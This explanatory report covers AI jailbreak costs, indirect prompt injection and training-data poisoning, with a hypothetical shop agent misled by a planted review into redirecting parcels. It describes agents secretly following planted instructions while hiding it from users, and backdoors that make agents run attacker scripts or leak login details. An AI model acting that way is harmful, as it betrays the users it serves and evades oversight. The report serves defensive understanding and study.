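Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data leaves the model with none to withhold, so it doesn't need a separate check on every request. However, legitimate users such as vaccine researchers also get poor answers. Filtering can reduce complex risks such as advice on weapons, but it doesn't help with offensive language, because the datasets are too large to clean of it.

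Knowledge filtered out of a model's training data can also be restored. Some developers of specialised protein and genome models leave dangerous viruses out of the training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that this filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't stop them outright, because an attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model on the missing sequences if they are public. In October 2026, UK AISI similarly found that filtering for open protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. An agent that can search the web might not need retraining, since it can look up what its training left out.

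The largest recent attempt is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, hacking material had got into the text used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and into the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. Moonshot removed it from both and kept the general coding material.

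The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports the company's own test results. The filtered model scored 81.0% at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Its failure rate doubled, but it still outperformed its predecessor. Much of hacking is ordinary programming put to bad use, and Moonshot wanted its model to program well. Filtering may work better for biology, because its dangerous parts are easier to separate from the rest.

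Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing an open-weight model that was better at hacking than any existing AI. A modest reduction in the model's hacking ability can achieve that if stronger closed models already exist.

### How much effort an expert needs

UK AISI has the longest public record of attacking commercial safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests in which staff posed as attackers. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

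The time experts need to jailbreak leading AI systems has risen sharply in some areas. AISI compares two such systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and needed a new jailbreak. The comparison covers only two systems on the most heavily defended subject, and part of the increase is because the old public method had stopped working. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

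On other subjects and systems the gains were much smaller. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of AISI's red team (the staff who simulate attacks) said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Requests outside the well-defended subjects took about ten minutes. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and it attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into defence.

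In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described the red team getting hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In another session, a chatbot refused to help make anthrax, then complied after staff used a program to send it thousands of prompts.

FAR.AI's July tests look more encouraging. Besides the 1,000 random combinations of known tricks described earlier, its testers tried 500 combinations on each model with expert guidance. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That puts the price of breaking the last two above $14,200, but only for this method, which draws on publicly documented tricks. A specialist can invent new ones, and seven hours of a specialist's time would cost much less. The comparison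 is loose, since AISI spent its seven hours on an earlier system, but it suggests that attackers are limited by skill rather than money.

### What a higher price buys

Nasr and colleagues consider a defence robust only if it withstands every adaptive attacker. They do not consider it secure in the way encryption is if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in a day. On this view, raising the time an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours changes little, because someone will spend the seven hours, and anyone who reads a universal jailbreak posted online can use it.

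AISI accepts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse, but argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Defenders can use this delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to repair software, strengthen rules and prepare.

Which view fits depends first on how much time the attacker can put in. Many people who might try will copy a prompt from a forum and give up after an hour, and they will probably fail against the best-defended models. A government's hacking unit can keep trying for seven hours or seven hundred. The people in between matter most for weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need detailed, reliable answers to most of a long series of questions, and could not tell when an answer was wrong. A jailbreak that works on only half the questions,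 or garbles the chemistry, would not be much use to them.

It also depends on how quickly the developer notices. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes *c* hours of work, that the developer closes each one after *t* days, and that the attacker's project needs access for *d* days. If *d* is longer than *t*, the attacker has to find about *d*/*t* jailbreaks, and the total work is roughly

*c* × *d*/*t* hours.

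The one complete jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Suppose each new jailbreak takes that long and the attacker's project lasts 90 days. If the developer closes each hole in three days, the attacker needs 30 jailbreaks and 3,000 hours. If the developer never notices, the attacker needs only 100 hours. The speed of repair can therefore matter as much as the strength of the filter.

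The formula is too favourable to the defender in one respect, because it assumes that every jailbreak is as hard to find as the first. Anthropic's account of its work with government testers mentions an automated system that started from a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step into an effective universal one. A jailbreak that has been only partly fixed gives an attacker a starting point for finding the next one.

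Fixing a jailbreak quickly also doesn't help when the attacker needs the model only once. A working exploit for a bank's software still does damage after the jailbreak that produced it is fixed. For that kind of harm, only *c* matters, and the strict view of Nasr and colleagues is much closer to correct.

Developers also hear of jailbreaks mostly from people who want them fixed. Amazon's researchers reported theirs, and Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks and set up a team to watch the reporting channels around the clock. A criminal with a good method has reason to keep it secret, so *t* is probably much longer for the worst attackers than in the public cases.

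The Fable 5 case suggests that a surviving jailbreak does not always defeat the purpose of a defence. The jailbreak was real, but it gave the user nothing that weaker, freely available models would not have provided. Anthropic acknowledges that a fully jailbreak-proof model is "probably impossible" and has drafted a framework for rating jailbreaks by severity, so that companies and governments can distinguish a minor lapse from one that unlocks a wide range of harmful outputs.

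Even a perfect filter on a closed model can hold back a particular ability only until an open model catches up. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Leaving data out of Kimi is an attempt to extend that period, but the 81% score suggests that it does so only a little.

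Larkfield's stakes and budgets are both small. Nobody will spend seven hours tricking a shop assistant to get a free kettle, but a trick that takes ten minutes to find may be worth the trouble, and the expensive filters guard against weapons and hacking, not improper refunds. Larkfield can cap refunds in code to limit what an attacker gains from each success, and check its refund log every day to limit how long a shared trick keeps working.

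## How hidden instructions in outside content take over an agent

Refund caps and daily log checks protect Larkfield from dishonest customers. Honest customers face a different risk if the shop's agent reads instructions that a stranger has planted. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the stranger can do it without having a Larkfield account or talking to the agent.

The attack works because instructions and outside content reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks on such applications to this weakness. Training can make a model give more weight to Larkfield's policy than to a product review, but this tendency is learned, much like refusal, and a cleverly written review can overcome it.

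### From a planted review to a stolen parcel

Suppose a thief posts a review of a popular kettle on Larkfield's website. Most of the review is about the kettle, but it also contains instructions for any AI system that reads the page to send the customer's open orders to a new address. The thief can hide the instructions from human readers by putting them where browsers don't display them, or by encoding them and relying on the model to decode them.

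Later a customer logs in and asks whether the kettle's lid leaks. The search program retrieves reviews that mention the lid, including the thief's, and the agent's software adds them to the model's input. If the planted passage looks enough like an instruction from Larkfield, or like the next step in the customer's request, the model will most likely call the tool that changes delivery addresses. The tool checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. It does, so the software changes the address and returns a confirmation to the model, which then answers the question about the lid.

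An agent can follow hidden instructions while showing the user only a helpful answer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this concealment in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, and note that the full record of an agent's tool calls is usually too long for anyone to check. In one of their test scenarios, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails, and a planted marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

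In a jailbreak the person typing is the attacker, but here that person is often the victim, and the attacker may never see the agent's reply. This makes some jailbreak defences much less useful. Filters for weapons or hacking content miss an instruction to change a delivery address, because the agent makes such changes for good reasons every day. Banning the account behind the bad request would punish the customer. However, refining the text is slow when the attacker can't see the agent's answers and, like Larkfield's thief, learns only whether a parcel arrives.

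Injections can have aims other than theft. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that keep a system busy with a long, pointless task, stop it from using its search tool, or make it misreport a source. They also describe how a malicious email could spread like a computer worm by making an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts.

### What two competitions found

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a public contest in March and April 2025 with backing from UK AISI and several AI developers. The contest tested 22 models as agents in 44 simulated scenarios, such as working as a medical clerk with access to patient records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their policies. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every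 scenario.

The contest allowed direct attacks by the agent's own user as well as indirect ones. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is large. Only about one in 29 individual attempts succeeded.

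Bengio and colleagues draw on this research for a chart in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It shows the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts, as reported by developers, for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The share fell over time but stayed fairly high. An earlier version of the chart, in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), showed that about half of attacks succeeded.

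Gray Swan also ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, which covered only indirect injection. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. But an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day, so even a 0.5% success rate is high.

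Attacks also carried over between models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, which presents the exchange as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model Larkfield uses can therefore still have a reasonable chance of success.

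### Ten tries and a hundred tries

If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 50% chance in ten tries implies *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%. The chance in a hundred tries would then be 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%.

Anthropic's published attack success rates for different numbers of tries allow a check on this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports them for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

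| Model | Success on one try | Tries | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, and the error grows with the number of tries. As with jailbreaks, the main reason is probably that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose that the attacker can never succeed in half of all scenarios, and that each try in the other half succeeds 13.4% of the time. A single try still succeeds 6.7% of the time on average. After ten tries the attacker has succeeded in 38% of scenarios, and after a hundred in 50%, which is the most they can reach. Real scenarios also vary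 in difficulty. Participants in the second competition broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Human attackers also learn from failure, so their later attempts are better. For several models in that competition, successes came faster for a stretch between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a method that had worked.

The thief targeting Larkfield writes one review, and each customer question that retrieves it gives the attack another try. These tries are far from independent, because the planted text is the same each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, the ones against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. A review that fools the agent once will probably fool it often. If it fails for the first few hundred customers, it may never work.

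### Models of 2026

By July 2026, attackers with 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, only slightly less than the 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Larkfield's choice of supplier could therefore change its exposure roughly tenfold.

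The same model can be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly when it worked through a graphical interface. Anthropic has since reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios against Opus 5 as a browser agent in the company's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, but attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

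Tests of other agents are less comforting. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tried 30 standard injections on two coding agents. Seven succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4 and five against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, a difference too small to rank them. But Claude Code completed only 36.7% of its assigned tasks under attack, compared with 70.0% for Codex. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, shows the same pattern. An AI judge found that 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better, at 8.4%, but its rate of finishing the user's task dropped from 75.0% to 52.6%. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work can therefore succeed even when the agent resists the planted instruction.

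### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Vassilev and colleagues liken prompt injection to SQL injection, the old database flaw, because both attacks smuggle instructions in as data.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. His objection is that the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token. Marking some tokens as data gives the model a hint that it may not follow.

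NIST and the NCSC disagree less than this suggests. Vassilev and colleagues use the comparison to explain the flaw, and they accept that current measures don't offer full protection. David C worries that it will lead web programmers to think a proper fix exists and that a vendor can sell it. The low rates for Opus 5 don't really answer this worry, because a parameterised query works against every input, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas a 0.2% success rate means some attacks still work and attackers can search for them.

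David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. By then many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults. Companies are now building generative AI into most of their applications at a similar stage of understanding.

### Training and detection

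Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority over the user's request, and to give both priority over anything in a retrieved document. Training clearly matters, because in the second competition a model's family predicted its resistance better than its general ability did. The correlation between ability and attack success was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant.

Agents are vulnerable because the model has to judge a passage's authority largely from how it looks, which attackers can fake. Zou and colleagues found that variants of one trick, placing a fake system prompt inside ordinary text, succeeded against every model and in every scenario they tested. Attackers also commonly insert text that imitates the model's own reasoning, as if it had already considered and approved the action.

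Detection means screening outside content for planted instructions before the model reads it. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Screening by another model is more flexible, but that model can also be fooled. Anthropic's added safeguards for Opus 4.6 reduced the chance of an attack succeeding within 200 attempts, but only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Larkfield can also watch for failed tool calls, because an attacker usually needs to try several versions before one works, and the early ones may leave traces.

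### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

If nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore planted text, the remaining option is to limit what the agent can do when the model follows it. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none, as Larkfield's agent did for the thief. David C's test is to imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool the agent can call. Larkfield would never let a stranger change delivery addresses, so its agent shouldn't be able to change them after reading a stranger's review.

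A model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges, a rule David C credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. After reading a public review, the agent could answer questions but not act on any customer's orders. After reading an emailed complaint, it could act only on the sender's orders. Ordinary code has to enforce this rule and also confirm who sent the email, because sender addresses are easy to fake.

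Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions. At Larkfield, one model could see only the customer's question and choose the tools. A second, with no tools, could read the reviews and return one of three permitted values: the lid leaks, it doesn't, or the reviews are unclear. The thief's text might make the second model return the wrong value, but that model couldn't pass on an address or name a tool. This restores some of the separation between instructions and data that parameterised queries give a database, but does so outside the model.

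An agent that can't act on instructions in outside text is less useful, because some of that text is supposed to steer it, such as a manufacturer's manual that explains how to register a warranty. Sandboxing, which cuts an agent off from the internet or the file system, also limits what it can do. Bengio and colleagues note that sandboxing doesn't suit tasks in which the agent has to act on the world directly.

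Larkfield could also ask the customer to approve each change of address. People tend to trust automated systems too readily, and they are likely to approve requests without checking them if the requests come often, so this works best for rare, high-stakes actions. The request should come from the shop's ordinary software and show the new address in full, because the thief's text could influence the wording if the model wrote the message.

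None of these measures protects the answer itself. A planted review can still lead the agent to tell a customer that a leaky lid doesn't leak, because permission checks don't detect false statements. This matters more when the answer is the decision, as in David C's example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides text telling the model to approve the application. Removing that system's tools wouldn't prevent this, because the candidate only wants a better score. David C suggests that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

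## How poisoned training data changes a model

A planted review can affect Larkfield's agent only while the review is in the model's input. Poisoned training data changes the weights, so the fault persists in every later conversation and every copy of the model. The attacker has to act months or years before anyone uses the model, and usually can't tell whether the poisoned text was used to train it.

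### Ways into the training data

An attacker can poison a dataset that is only a list of web addresses by buying domain names that their owners have let lapse, then putting anything there for later downloaders to collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that this attack would work on ten popular image datasets. For $60 a year, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. In a simulated attack on their own copy of that dataset, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made the resulting model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

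Attackers can also poison training data by timing their edits to Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. The copying software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given page. If the attacker edits the page just before then, the false text stays in the copy even after a volunteer removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimate that attackers could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% of articles in the other languages they examined. Limits on rapid editing would probably keep the real figures lower.

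Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. Six of the datasets now publish a digital fingerprint of each image, so that download software can discard any image that has changed. The check also discards images with harmless changes, and in one dataset of 3.3 million images only 1.1 million still matched. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each copy for a day while volunteers correct it. Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already bought lapsed domains to poison them, and found none.

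Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people than pretraining data, so each person has more influence. Open collections of instructions and model answers often accept examples from volunteers, and companies also buy examples from contractors. A dishonest contributor can submit poisoned examples directly, without relying on a web crawler to collect them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to make a model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative.

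Human feedback can be poisoned in a similar way. Raters choose the better of two answers, and a dishonest rater can pick the harmful one whenever the request contains a trigger. The model then learns to give harmful answers when the trigger is present.

### What poisoned text can teach

Making a large model worse at everything is hard, because such models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data. Changing how a model behaves on a narrow target takes much less poisoned data.

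Poisoning can target a single topic. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted text that always favoured one answer, such as that one brand of printer is better than another or that California is larger than Texas. This needs no trigger, so it can affect any user who asks about the subject. A kettle manufacturer might want to make Larkfield's agent favour its products in this way.

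A backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested three backdoors, which made a model produce gibberish, repeat its private prompt or comply with harmful requests, as well as poisoning that made it prefer certain brands. They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on it, and then fine-tuned the models as chatbots. After fine-tuning, every effect was still measurable except compliance with harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Because it degrades the model's output only when the trigger is present, a publisher could put the trigger on its pages to stop AI systems from using them.

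### The 250-document experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so a fixed share of poisoned data was also a fixed amount. Their results therefore can't show whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. Developers normally train larger models on more text, which would make each generation harder to poison than the last if the attacker needs a fixed share, but would give no protection if the attacker needs a fixed number of documents.

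Souly and colleagues, from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard amount, which comes to 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

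Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public text, then a short string that served as the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense. To test for this, the team gave each model 300 openings of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, which is roughly how improbable each token is. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

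With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the models still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent. With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 500, models of all sizes learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, when they had read the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest training set, that is

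420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000. The same documents make up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, a share about 22 times larger.

If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model would require 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents, roughly 620 times as many as the experiment needed. The smallest model would require about 7,100 documents.

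The 0.1% figure is a weak test, though, because nobody had shown it to be the minimum. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack still worked at 0.001%, which is a fairer test. That share implies about 1,550 poisoned documents for the 13-billion-parameter model, which is more than it needed, and 71 for the 600-million-parameter model, which is too few, since 100 failed. In Zhang and colleagues' training set, 0.001% was a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. The two studies therefore agree reasonably well if an attack needs a few hundred documents whatever the size of the corpus.

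It is less certain why extra clean text doesn't cancel the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The trigger is also rare in ordinary text, which helps backdoors survive fine-tuning and probably helps here too.

The pattern held in fine-tuning. The team used OpenAI's public service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In every case success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The formula they fitted to these runs, for *m* poisoned examples in a set of *n*, is

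success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*m*).

By this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the training data grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the exact figure matters less than how small it is.

### How far the result reaches

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without turning the model into a chatbot. Gibberish is a crude behaviour that does little harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the experiment makes data-pipeline poisoning more plausible, but notes that it doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The experiment also stopped before realistic safety training, which may remove some backdoors.

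No published experiment shows whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant in much larger models or grows with the training data. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a model with 520 billion parameters, 40 times as many as the largest in the experiment, that might need 11 trillion training tokens. If the number stayed constant, 250 documents would still be enough, whereas a fixed 0.1% of the training data would be about 6.5 million documents.

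The attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. In the experiment, the researchers put them there themselves. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of success for an attacker who can only post comments on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comment sections on 3.4%. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into stored copies. Filters for language and quality then let through 5.5% of those pages. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that a poisoned comment ends up in the training data.

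At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. But they didn't post anything on live sites, where spam controls could reduce the odds. Other developers may also filter differently. Their comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment ran to 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not be enough.

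What poisoned text says also affects whether it survives data processing. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to shift a model's preferences. The best-known number is for gibberish poison, which is therefore among the easier kinds to filter out.

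### Backdoors that make an agent act

Poisoning that makes an agent run an attacker's command is more dangerous than poisoning that makes a chatbot babble, because it can give the attacker control of a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues reported the first evidence that poisoned pretraining text can make an agent do this. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then fine-tuned them on clean data to work as agents that issue computer commands. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one memorised command gives lasting access.

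The team compared two kinds of poisoned text. Demonstrations were example conversations in which a request contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change, that mentioned the connection between trigger and command as a fact.

They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker must later place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker has nothing more to do after poisoning the data.

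When the trigger was a file path, declarations made the 4-billion-parameter model issue the command on 92.7% of test prompts within 32 tries, and on 50.9% of single tries. Demonstrations did so on 3.2% of prompts within 32 tries. When the trigger was a rare string, the rates within 32 tries were 10.5% for declarations and 0.0% for demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean fine-tuning overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a stated "fact" uncorrected. File paths that never appeared in the poisoned data worked as well as those that did. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models.

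Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger and declarations, the success rate within 32 tries was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as exposed, but results from three small models are weak evidence for that.

This attack needed many more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did. At the full 0.1% poisoning rate, the corpus contained about 500,000 of them. When the team cut that to 2,500, the rare string still triggered the command within 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents scored only 0.8%, so the figures at this end of the range are mostly noise. They show that the backdoor can survive a severe cut in poisoned documents, but they don't support applying the 250 figure to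 agents.

### Fixed number or fixed share

In *SilentCall*, another study of agents, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a backdoor that sends the user's login details to the attacker once the system date reaches a chosen year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

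| Planted behaviour | Study | Stage and model size | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion | 100 | Failed |
| Gibberish | Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Answering in German | Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 | Over 80% of answers |
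| Sending out login details | Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 4 billion | About 1,000 | At least 90% of triggered requests in many runs |
| Running a script, rare trigger | Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 4 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries |
| Running a script, rare trigger | Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 4 billion | About 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts within 32 tries |

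The evidence that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough is strong for backdoors with a distinctive trigger, but that number varies with the behaviour and the details of training. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, changing the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, changed the number needed from 90 to 20. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) varied only which poisoned examples the attacker selected, not how many, and found success rates from 3% to 80%. Most experiments pick the examples at random, so they probably underestimate what a careful attacker could achieve.

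The share of poisoned data still matters in some settings, and it affected how well the login-stealing backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker who wants to hide the backdoor therefore needs enough clean data as well as enough poisoned data.

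Poisoned human ratings may also follow a different rule. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the ratings failed to produce a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers generally. Poisoning 5% would require many dishonest raters.

The evidence on poison without a trigger is harder to interpret. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the preference shifted by about 19 percentage points at every size. Clean fine-tuning reduced the shift to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, so larger models kept less of the poison. Hu and colleagues found the reverse with backdoors. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations corrects a general bias but rarely affects behaviour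 that depends on an unusual trigger. The two studies also cover mostly different model sizes, so the trend may change as models grow.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported fine-tuning experiments in which clean data made the poison work. Both sides of the dispute above assume that clean data either dilutes poison or has no effect on it.

In the main experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A model can still pick up traits from unrelated data like this if it started from the same weights as the model that wrote the data. But a fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A new copy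 fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists supply a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the German either to the task or to the name, and the task is the more prominent feature. Clean lists show the same task without the name and without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple model. With *p* poisoned and *n* clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger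 is present is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*)).

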